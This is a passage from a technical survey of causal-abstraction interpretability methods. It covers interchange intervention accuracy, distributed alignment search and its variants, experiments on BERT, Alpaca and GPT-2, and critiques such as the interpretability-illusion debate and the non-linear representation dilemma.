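*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* predates IIA and was the group's first attempt to apply the formal theory to a trained language model. It described a three-stage procedure: write the hypothesis as a causal model, search for an alignment, and test each candidate alignment with interchange interventions.

The test case was MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference), a dataset that Geiger and others had generated earlier from templates. Each example is a pair of sentences that both combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread", since the second sentence means that every angry baker eats some bread. The labels come from MacCartney and Manning's natural logic, applied up a tree from pairs of matching words to phrases to whole sentences. This algorithm has many intermediate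 variables, while MoNLI's had one, so Geiger and colleagues had more hypotheses to test.

They used the dataset's hardest train-test split. Its training examples are provably the smallest set from which a simple symbolic model could learn to solve all the others, so a network that memorises them will do badly on the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training | Test |
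|---|---|---|
| CBoW (averages word vectors) | 88.04 | 53.99 |
| TreeNN (network shaped like a tree) | 67.01 | 53.73 |
| CompTreeNN (tree network built for this task) | 99.65 | 80.21 |
| BiLSTM (reads the words in both directions) | 99.42 | 46.32 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.99 | 88.50 |

BERT outperformed the model whose structure copied the algorithm's tree. Without pretraining, BERT reached only about 49% accuracy. The BiLSTM learned its training examples almost perfectly but failed on new ones.

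One explanation for BERT's success is that it had learned to represent something like the algorithm's tree in its layers. To test this, Geiger and colleagues simplified the full algorithm in several ways, tried many locations in BERT for the remaining variables, and ran interchange interventions for each candidate. They concluded that BERT "partially realizes" the natural logic model's causal structure and that the BiLSTM doesn't.

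The contrast with the BiLSTM is less informative than it looks, because an algorithm that is always right cannot be an abstraction of a network that is wrong more than half the time. The BiLSTM would have failed as a whole even without any swaps. A network that was about as accurate as BERT but worked differently would have been a harder control. The abstract also goes further than the finding, moving from BERT realizing "parts of" the causal structure to a demonstration that BERT's representations "encode the compositional structure" of the dataset. A network could compute the relation between two noun phrases as the algorithm does and still combine the results differently.

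For Geiger and colleagues, a successful alignment explains what a location in the network encodes and how the rest of the network uses it. In the addition example, researchers would learn this about a location where the intermediate sum *x* + *y* passes every test. The activations there might also correlate with *z*, and a probe might detect it, but Geiger and colleagues would say that the location does not causally represent *z*. They changed what it means for a network to represent something by excluding information that has no effect downstream.

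Geiger and colleagues used the same standard to judge feature attribution. Integrated gradients, a well-known attribution method, moves step by step from a neutral baseline to the actual input and averages the effect of small changes in each feature along the way. They showed that its scores are averages of true causal effects, so it passes a test that probes fail. But they objected that a list of effects, one per neuron, doesn't test a hypothesis about how the parts work together.

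### Degrees of abstraction

In the 2020 study, a "partial" result meant that the algorithm fitted some groups of inputs exactly. IIA measures partial fit differently, by averaging over all the swaps. Suppose a network stores a variable in two formats, one for each half of its inputs. Swaps succeed within each half but fail between halves, so IIA is 50%. A network that produced the predicted answer on a random half of the swaps would have the same IIA. Searching for groups of inputs that the algorithm fits exactly, as in the 2020 study, could distinguish the two networks.

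In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues place IIA in a family of measures they call approximate transformation. A researcher chooses a probability distribution over interventions, a function that scores how close two states of the high-level model are, and a statistic that summarises the scores. IIA is the special case in which the score is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. The researcher can then call the algorithm an approximate abstraction if the result passes a chosen cutoff.

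One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a coarse model that adds only multiples of 10. If we round 17 and 25 down, the coarse model gives 10 + 20 = 30, but the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40. The coarse model is off by 10 whenever the last digits carry, which happens in 45 of their 100 combinations, so the average error is 4.5. Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt had earlier proposed a measure that takes the largest error instead, which would be 10 here. A worst-case measure rules out rare but serious failures, but no one can check every intervention on a large language model, and we can estimate an average from a sample.

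### How much a sample of swaps can establish

Even a small dataset like MoNLI allows millions of swaps at a single location. Researchers usually run a few thousand and report the percentage that succeeded. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), Amir Asiaee, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, worked out what can be concluded from such a percentage. Asiaee treats IIA as an unknown average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and each swap as one draw from that population.

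If the number of swaps *n* is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)), where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At 95% confidence, 1,000 swaps give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes more than 18,000 swaps. So 1,000 swaps are too few to show by this method that an alignment scoring 91% is better than one scoring 88%.

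In practice, researchers watch the score as it comes in and may stop when it looks good, which invalidates the formula. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, no matter when the researcher stops. The simplest version divides the accepted risk δ among all possible stopping points, giving the *n*th a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²). This makes the margin wider, about 4.6 points after 5,000 swaps instead of 1.9.

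A second version gets narrower intervals by imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate value of the true average. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The method can therefore rule out any value against which the gambler's money has grown that much. It adapts to how much the scores vary, so it needs far fewer swaps when nearly all of them succeed.

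Asiaee tried both on a network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. The high-level model was a smaller version of the network, keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, rather than a readable algorithm. The test swapped each kept neuron with a fixed probability, and the table shows how often the two networks then agreed.

| How the layer was reduced | Each neuron swapped with probability 0.1 | Each neuron swapped with probability 0.5 |
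|---|---|---|
| Dropping the neurons that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging neurons by learned linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Dropping neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild swaps, the betting method certified that the first reduction agreed with the original at least 90% of the time after only 64 tests, while the simpler method needed 1,141. With heavy swaps, no reduction reached 90% by either method. The networks were the same in both cases, so a claim of 99% agreement is incomplete unless it specifies how the experimenter chose the swaps. The result also depended on how Asiaee scored agreement. With heavy swaps, one setup scored 67.4% when he compared the predicted digits and 57.8% when he compared the predicted probabilities.

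Researchers can also focus sampling on the swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they give those swaps less weight in the average. In Asiaee's experiments, this helped find failures but roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify an alignment that was already good, from 64 to 131.

His warning about selection applies to the search for alignments. If researchers try many locations and report the best, its score is probably too high, because it was chosen partly by luck. One correction divides the accepted risk of error by the number of candidates. For 36 locations, as in the 2020 study of BERT, this widens the margin of error with 1,000 swaps each from 4.3 to about 6 points. Running a fresh set of swaps at the chosen location also removes the bias. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues ran every possible swap at the location they chose.

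Asiaee separates this problem of estimation from identification, which is whether the proposed abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. His intervals address only estimation. They can establish that a network and an algorithm agree on at least 95% of a given population of swaps, but not that those swaps were the right ones to test.

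## Distributed alignment search

The experiments of 2020 and 2021 swapped whole activation vectors, and the formal definition of an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons. Neither works well if a network spreads one variable over many neurons that also encode other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to address this problem. DAS leaves the network unchanged and uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to learn where a vector encodes a variable.

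### Why swapping neurons can fail

In their general theory, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes AND. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and it should output 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons store the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂

*y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. The output neuron computes the weighted sum 1.28*y*₁ + 0.60*y*₂, which undoes the rotation and equals *x*₁ + *x*₂. The output is 1 if the sum is 2, and 0 otherwise.

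The hypothesis is that the network stores each input in its own variable and then combines the two. One test runs the base input (0, 1) but swaps in the first variable's value from the source input (1, 1). The algorithm then combines 1 from the source with 1 from the base and returns 1. The table shows two ways of making the same swap in the network.

| Run | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | Weighted sum | Output |
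|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Source (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Base, with *y*₁ copied from the source | 1.28 | 0.94 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Base, with the first un-rotated coordinate copied from the source | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 |

For the last row, the researcher un-rotates both hidden vectors to (0, 1) and (1, 1), copies the first coordinate across, and rotates the result back. Only this swap gives the algorithm's answer. Changing *x*₁ from 0 to 1 should raise *y*₁ by 0.94 and lower *y*₂ by 0.34. Copying *y*₁ alone raises *y*₁ without lowering *y*₂, which accounts for the extra 0.20.

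Replacing the requirement that the sum be exactly 2 with a cutoff would not fix the problem. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), copying *y*₁ gives a sum of 1.64, and the output should be 0. With base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), it gives 1.56, and the output should be 1, so no cutoff puts both sums on the correct side. A researcher who tested only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that this network doesn't implement the algorithm.

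Distributed alignment search builds on a 1986 proposal by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky that a network's representations may make sense only in coordinates that don't match its individual neurons.

### The intervention and the loss

The swap in the last row is a distributed interchange intervention. Let *h*_b and *h*_s be the activation vectors at one place in the network on the base and the source, each with *n* numbers. Let *R* be a matrix with *k* rows and *n* columns, whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. Then *Rh* gives the vector's coordinates along those *k* directions, and the intervention is

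*h*_new = *h*_b + *R*ᵀ(*Rh*_s − *Rh*_b)

where *R*ᵀ, the transpose of *R*, turns a change in the *k* coordinates back into a change in all *n* neurons. Whatever is perpendicular to the *k* directions keeps its value from the base. In the AND network, *R* is the single row (0.94, −0.34). The base's coordinate along it is 0 and the source's is 1, so the intervention adds (0.94, −0.34) to the base's (0.34, 0.94), which gives (1.28, 0.60). If each row of *R* picked out one neuron, the formula would describe an ordinary swap of neurons. To test several variables at once, a researcher gives each its own set of rows.

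We know the rotation in the AND network because someone built it in, but in a trained network we have to search for it. DAS does this as follows.

1. The researcher writes the high-level model, chooses one of its variables, and chooses a site (usually the vector at one layer and token position) and a subspace size *k*.
2. The high-level model supplies the answer that each swap should produce for many pairs of base and source inputs.
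3. The network processes a base and its source, the current version of *R* determines what to swap, and the base run continues to its answer.
4. Gradient descent adjusts *R* so that the expected answer becomes more probable. The weights of the network stay frozen.
5. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The quantity that gradient descent reduces is

ℓ(*R*) = Σ CE(network's output on *b* after the swap from *s*, high-level model's output on *b* after the swap from *s*)

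summed over the training pairs (*b*, *s*). CE is cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the expected answer. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Since the loss changes smoothly with *R*, gradient descent can follow it, whereas IIA jumps whenever an answer flips. Standard software keeps the rows of *R* perpendicular during training.

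A researcher can also swap activations along the directions a linear probe finds. But a probe's training favours directions from which a classifier can read the variable, while DAS favours directions along which a swap changes the network's answer in the predicted way. DAS trains on the high-level model's final answers, so it needs no labels for the hidden variable.

### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. This time they trained the network instead of building it by hand. It had three hidden layers and got every answer right, even on objects it had never seen. They compared three hypotheses about the network's intermediate variables: that it computes both equalities, that it computes only the first, and that it only stores the identity of the first object.

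For comparison, they also searched for alignments with groups of whole neurons, and took the neuron alignment nearest to the one DAS found. The table gives the best first-layer IIA for each method. Chance is about 0.50.

| Hypothesis | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neuron alignment nearest to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
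| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

DAS scores much higher than the neuron methods, although the comparison somewhat favors DAS. The neuron search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, which is probably why it scored 0.60 while the neuron alignment closest to the one DAS found scored 0.73. The DAS scores are also the best of three runs, and they were measured on the training pairs instead of held-out ones.

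A perfect score for "first equality" does not show whether the subspace stores the equality itself or the two objects, from which later layers could compute the equality. To find out, the team trained a second rotation inside the subspace DAS had found and looked for a part that holds the first object alone. IIA was 0.51, so they concluded that the network had computed the equality and discarded the objects.

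The same check gave the opposite result on MoNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with and without "not". Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly, then applied DAS only to the marker token from which BERT's answer is read, because a rotation covering all tokens would have been too large. In layer 9 they found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, in which 256 of the 768 dimensions represented whether one noun entails the other and another 256 represented whether the sentences contain a negation. In 2020, their algorithm had fit about 9% of the examples exactly.

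The subspace for the relation between the nouns had perfect IIA, but it split almost perfectly into one part for each noun, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The researchers concluded that what had looked like a representation of lexical entailment was really a "data structure" made of two word identities. The subspace still had perfect IIA because swapping both words also swaps their relation. A variable can therefore pass every swap without being the most accurate description of what the site holds.

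The comparison with neuron methods is less reliable for BERT, because the neuron search's nine scores are identical to those in the hierarchical equality experiment. The networks and layers differ, so this looks like a copying error. The alignment nearest to DAS never scored above 0.51.

Finally, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solve hierarchical equality only by chance. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the results as evidence that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour out of random structure. But the results also show that DAS can raise IIA in a wide enough network even when the network implements no algorithm, and critics later built on this.

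### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS still requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions each variable gets. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every size would mean running DAS 1,024 times, and trying only a few risks missing the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size too.

Boundless DAS rotates the whole vector and gives each variable a consecutive stretch of the rotated coordinates. The ends of a stretch, *b*₁ and *b*₂, are numbers that gradient descent can move. The weight of coordinate *k* in the stretch is

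*M*(*k*) = σ((*k* − *b*₁)/β) × σ((*b*₂ − *k*)/β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and β sets how blurred the ends are. Suppose the stretch runs from 0 to 200. With β = 50, coordinate 150 has a weight of 0.70 and coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.27. With β = 5, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0.

During training, each rotated coordinate *k* is a weighted average of its source and base values, with weights *M*(*k*) and 1 − *M*(*k*). The weights are fractional at first because gradient descent can only move a boundary if a small move has a small effect on the loss. Wu and colleagues gradually lower the temperature β, then round every weight to 0 or 1 at the end, so that the final test is an ordinary distributed interchange intervention. If a variable is not represented at a site, the range of coordinates assigned to it there can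 shrink to zero.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters. The instruction gave a lower and an upper limit, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and asked for "yes" if the price that followed lay between them and "no" otherwise. Alpaca could do this task without further training, whereas earlier studies in the program had used small networks that researchers trained for the task being studied. The team used only limits that were $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Within it, the model answered correctly 85% of the time.

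They wrote four algorithms, each of which always gives the right answer:

- Left boundary: check whether the price is above the lower limit, and leave the upper limit for the final step.
- Left and right boundary: check the price against each limit separately, and say yes if it passes both checks.
- Midpoint distance: compute the middle of the bracket, and say yes if the price is within half the bracket's width of it.
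- Bracket identity: carry the two limits forward as a single variable, and compare the price with them at the end.

The team trained Boundless DAS separately at each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, in 7 of the model's 32 layers. The table shows the best IIA at any of these locations, next to the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
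|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms scored at least 0.36 higher than the random rotation, while the other two scored at most 0.12 higher. The baseline differs between algorithms because the swaps change the expected answer more often under some than under others. The IIA of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes puts the model in a state from which it answers better.

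Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the problem with two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. The algorithm with only the left variable scored higher, but this doesn't contradict their conclusion, because that algorithm is the two-variable one with the right-hand check left out of the alignment. Aligning two variables together is also harder. The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker, because the team did not search the tokens where the limits appear, which come before the price, and the model could represent the bracket or its midpoint there. They acknowledged that failing to find a structure with Boundless DAS doesn't prove the structure is absent, and that they could only test the algorithms they had thought of.

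The scores were high around layer 10 at one token shortly after the price. They dropped at the next few tokens and rose again at the last token in later layers. The team interprets this to mean that Alpaca finishes the boundary checks early and later copies the results to the place where it writes its answer. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

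Because the rotation matrix has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, the alignment might simply have fitted the training examples. The best evidence that it did not comes from tests in which the team kept the alignment fixed and changed the task:

- They learned an alignment for the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first and 0.95 on the second.
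- They put irrelevant text, generated by GPT-4, in front of the instruction. The two-variable algorithm's IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 before.
- They asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". IIA was again 0.83, with the main losses near the output, where the model has to choose its words.

The Alpaca study also applied the method to a model with the same design but random weights, which almost never gave a correct answer. At some tokens, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) still reached 69%, about what a model that always gave the most common answer would get (66%). The learned swaps pushed the output toward "yes" or "no" without telling the two cases apart, and they could be trained to push it toward "dog" and "give" just as well. The random model's IIA fell to 0% on the transfer tests. Alpaca's high IIA is convincing largely because it held up on those tests.

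### The choice of site

Boundless DAS removed the search over subspace sizes, but someone still has to choose the layer and the token. The subspace it finds at one site gives no information about other sites, and several sites may score well for different reasons. For example, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to judge a logical formula that is true if conditions 1 and 2 both hold or if condition 3 holds. DAS found the final answer almost perfectly at the last token, but with an IIA of only about 0.78 at an earlier token in layer 7.

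To interpret the 0.78, they returned to the idea behind the 2020 study and looked for groups of inputs within which nearly all swaps succeed. They found two groups, separated by whether conditions 1 and 2 both hold, and the swaps that fail are those between the groups. When conditions 1 and 2 don't both hold, the answer depends only on condition 3, so within that group a site that tracks only condition 3 looks the same as a site that holds the answer.

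A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose the site holds only condition 3 and each condition is true half the time. If condition 3 is true in the source, the algorithm and the network both output "true". If it is false, they agree only when the base and source match on whether conditions 1 and 2 both hold, which happens in 10 of 16 cases. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the measured value.

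Li and colleagues used the failure to improve the hypothesis. They added "conditions 1 and 2 both hold" to the high-level model as a separate variable, searched again, and found an almost perfect alignment for it at another token. An intermediate DAS score can thus mean that the site holds part of the proposed variable, and the pattern of failures can help identify which part.

### Cheaper searches

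The search over sites uses more compute than any other part of DAS. Each combination of layer and token position needs its own training run, and the original method also needs a separate run for each subspace size. For one variable in a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trying every layer and every size takes 48 runs. Researchers have reduced the number of runs with rules of thumb, such as assuming that a model stores information about a person or a city at the last token of the name, but this doesn't hold for all names.

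In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose the tokens. It takes a plain-language description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on the base and the source. It then pairs tokens from the two inputs and picks a subspace for the concept. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", it should pair the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and the swap should make the model continue with "France". The hypernetwork gets the subspace by reflecting a fixed one along a vector that it computes for each concept. Reflection keeps the subspace's directions perpendicular, as the swap requires.

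RAVEL is a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other things. Its score averages how often a swap changes the attribute it should and how often it leaves the other attributes alone. In Llama 3 8B, HyperDAS scored 84.7, while a version of DAS that handles many attributes but always swaps at the last token of the name scored 76.0. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train for one attribute, but it needs less memory for all 23 attributes, 68 GB instead of 110 GB, because one hypernetwork handles them all. Researchers still have to choose the layer by hand.

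The extra flexibility makes the earlier concern about random networks more serious, since a powerful hypernetwork may steer the model instead of finding what is there. Sun and colleagues described one way this could happen. The hypernetwork could detect whether the base prompt asks about the attribute in the description, and make an effective swap only if it does. It would then score well without having located the attribute. They blocked this shortcut by hiding that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork, and added a penalty that discourages it from pairing one source token with several base tokens.

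One HyperDAS result makes the localization claim less secure than the headline score suggests. HyperDAS usually read the attribute from the last token of the name in the source input but wrote it into the second-to-last token in the base input. If the concept had a single location, the method should read from and write to the same place. Forcing it to treat base and source alike lowered its score to 76.9, barely above the simpler method's 76.0.

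*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows down the candidate sites before training anything. It runs the algorithm and the network on the same pairs of inputs and records how swapping each variable in the algorithm, or each candidate site in the network, changes the output. It then matches variables to sites with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. A version for large networks lets irrelevant sites go unmatched. The result can serve as an alignment itself, or it can be used to choose the layer where DAS is applied.

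| Task | Full DAS | With PLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, small network | IIA 0.997 in 184 seconds | 0.993 in 3.9 seconds (PLOT alone) |
| Adding 4-bit numbers, small recurrent network | 0.991 in 54.7 seconds | 0.991 in 15.2 seconds (PLOT, then DAS) |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 in 510 minutes | 0.875 in 25 minutes (PLOT, then DAS) |

The multiple-choice questions are of the form "The sky is blue. What color is the sky?", followed by four lettered colors. The algorithm finds the position of the right color, then the corresponding letter. Using PLOT lowered IIA for the position from 0.922 to 0.881, which accounts for nearly all the lost accuracy. The two methods did about equally well on the letter. Chang and colleagues chose their settings on one set of input pairs and measured IIA on another, which avoids the selection problem that Asiaee warned of.

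The PLOT results also bear on how much the rotation matters. On hierarchical equality, PLOT scored 0.993 with the original neurons, while the 2023 neuron search scored only 0.60. The networks differed, and PLOT's interventions are more flexible than plain swaps because they combine neurons with different weights and can scale the size of the change. Still, part of the earlier gap probably came from a weak search over neurons. In binary addition, the original neurons did much worse. PLOT's best alignment with them scored 0.79, compared with 0.94 when it used the directions along which the activations vary most, and 0.99 when DAS learned the directions.

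## Does a learned alignment show what the network computes?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace of the network's activations where swapping values between inputs changes the network's answers as the algorithm predicts. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore shows that a researcher can control the network through that subspace, but not that the network normally uses the subspace that way. Critics have given three reasons to doubt that it does: a swap may work by a route that the network never uses, a flexible enough search may align any network with any algorithm, and several algorithms may pass the same tests.

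### A direction that works for the wrong reason

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described what they called an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

1. Researchers treat a successful swap along a direction as evidence that the network stores the variable there.
2. A direction can combine two parts. One part varies with the variable, but nothing later in the network reads it, so it is "disconnected". The other would affect the output, but ordinary inputs never change it, so it is "dormant".
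3. A swap along the combined direction uses the variation in the disconnected part to move the dormant part, and the output changes.
4. DAS judges a direction only by the answers after the swap, so it can accept a combination like this.

A successful swap is therefore not enough to show that the network stores the variable in that place.

A network with three hidden neurons can show the problem. Given a number *x*, it should return *x*. Neurons *n*₁ and *n*₃ both hold *x*, *n*₂ is always 0, and the output is 2*n*₂ + *n*₃. The output doesn't use *n*₁, so *x* reaches it only through *n*₃. The table shows a base input of 3, a source input of 7, and three ways of swapping.

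| Run | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, *x* = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Source, *x* = 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Base, with *n*₃ copied from the source | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Base, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ copied from the source | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base, swapped along the diagonal between *n*₁ and *n*₂ | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The diagonal direction weights *n*₁ and *n*₂ equally. The source exceeds the base by 4 on *n*₁ and by 0 on *n*₂, so a swap along the diagonal adds 2 to each. Neuron *n*₂, which is 0 for every input, then adds 4 to the output. The same arithmetic works for every pair of inputs, so the diagonal has perfect IIA although the network doesn't use it. Gradient descent therefore doesn't favor *n*₃ over the diagonal. The fourth row shows that the diagonal's apparent role is an illusion, because copying both neurons in full includes their diagonal component, yet has no effect.

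Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied a learned direction in GPT-2 small on a name-completion task. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They trained the direction on the neurons of one MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately. Swapping only the component along this direction between sentences shifted the model's preference between the names, although swapping the values of all the neurons had almost no effect. Most of the shift disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore.

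MLPs offer a lot of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the rest of the model. By contrast, the same check left the effect largely intact for a direction in the vector passed between layers, at a point where earlier work had located the relevant information. The team also found illusory directions in a model recalling facts, and argued that this helps explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer does not seem to store.

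### The Stanford reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it.

This seems to happen in a simple network that adds *x* and *z*. Its two hidden neurons are *n*₁ = *x* + *z* and *n*₂ = *x* − *z*, and its output copies *n*₁. Changes in *x* move the activations along one diagonal and changes in *z* move them along the other, so each variable appears to have its own direction. If the base is *x* = 1, *z* = 4, the neurons are 5 and −3. If the source is *x* = 3, *z* = 2, they are 5 and 1. Swapping along the direction for *x* produces 7 and −1, so the output is 7, which is the source's 3 plus the base's 4. But *n*₂ is disconnected from the output, and *n*₁ has the same value in both runs. By the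 definition above, the swap works by combining a disconnected part with a part that is dormant for this pair.

Makelov's side could reply that the definition is right about this case. On their reading, the network has already added the two numbers by this layer, and nothing uses the leftover *n*₂. Both readings predict the same result for every swap, but they differ over whether a network must later use a difference to represent it. In 2025, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald made the related point that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

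Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions found in practice were artifacts of how the critics had trained and evaluated their directions. Better training and evaluation may well reduce the number of illusions, but they can't rule out all of them, because the diagonal in the three-neuron network works on every pair of inputs, including pairs not used to find it.

The two sides ended up disagreeing less than their papers' titles suggest. Geiger became a co-author of the 2024 conference version of the critics' paper, which says that subspace swaps are not intrinsically unfit for interpretability but need additional evidence. In the three-neuron case, the output does depend on *x*, and only the claim about where the network keeps *x* is false. The objection is therefore strongest against claims about location, which are a large part of what researchers use DAS for.

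### The assumption behind the rotation

DAS assumes that each variable has its own linear subspace, whose directions may combine several neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode information this way. One reason to believe it is that the parts of a transformer layer multiply their input by a matrix, so they can pick out a direction in a single step.

The simplest version, in which each concept is a single direction, has well-documented exceptions. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. DAS can still handle the circle by swapping the whole plane it lies in.

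Róbert Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger found a harder case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry a single vector forward, to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks marked each token's position by the order of magnitude of its representation instead of its direction.

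Decimal notation is similar. We can store the sequence 3, 7, 2 as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72, a single point on a line. Someone who knows the scale of each position can change the 7 to a 5 by subtracting 0.2. Swapping the value along the line replaces all three digits, and no other direction holds the second digit alone. Csordás and colleagues trained interventions that learned a scale for each position, and used them to predict and change the tokens. Larger networks learned linear representations for the same task.

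Two of the authors had helped develop DAS, so the Stanford group knew that a search limited to rotations could miss a real variable. The group's general theory already allowed for this possibility. The operation that turned 347 into 397 by setting the tens digit is also not a swap along a direction. The obvious remedy is to let the search use curved maps as well as rotations, but this makes another objection much more serious.

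### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes trivial if there is no limit on the map between a network and an algorithm. Their theorem covers the kind of test that researchers run in practice, in which a reversible map turns each layer's activations into new coordinates, each variable of the algorithm gets some of those coordinates, and the replacement values come from runs on real inputs. The map is a rotation in DAS, but the theorem allows any reversible function.

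The theorem needs five assumptions.

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all possible texts and of all digital images of a given size.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so that no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
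4. The network is wide and deep enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own coordinate, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Theorem 1 states that, under these assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network. Suppose a network adds three digits by first computing *x* + *y*. With some choice of map, the network would pass every interchange intervention for an algorithm that first computes *y* + *z*.

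The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

### How the map does the algorithm's work

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. A simplified version with two coordinates, one for the algorithm's variable and one spare, shows the main idea. If the inputs are numbered, the map can send the activations for input 17 to (17, 17) and those for input 42 to (42, 42). Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, and so determines the value the algorithm's variable would have. This step assumes that different inputs produce different activations.

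If 17 is the base and 42 is the source, swapping the variable's coordinate gives (42, 17). Ordinary runs never produce this pair because their two coordinates always match, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give the answer the algorithm requires for this swap, and the map uses those. Each answer has uncountably many suitable activations, but there are only countably many swaps, so the map never has to use the same activations twice and remains reversible.

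The map is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of base and source. It contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to read them out. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting because it needs perfect information about both the activations and the network. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited sample, or whether a learned map would work on new inputs.

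### Maps that gradient descent can find

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how well alignments could be learned in practice. They compared three kinds of map, which were one that only selects neurons, an orthogonal matrix as in DAS, and a reversible neural network that can transform the space nonlinearly. They measured IIA on held-out pairs.

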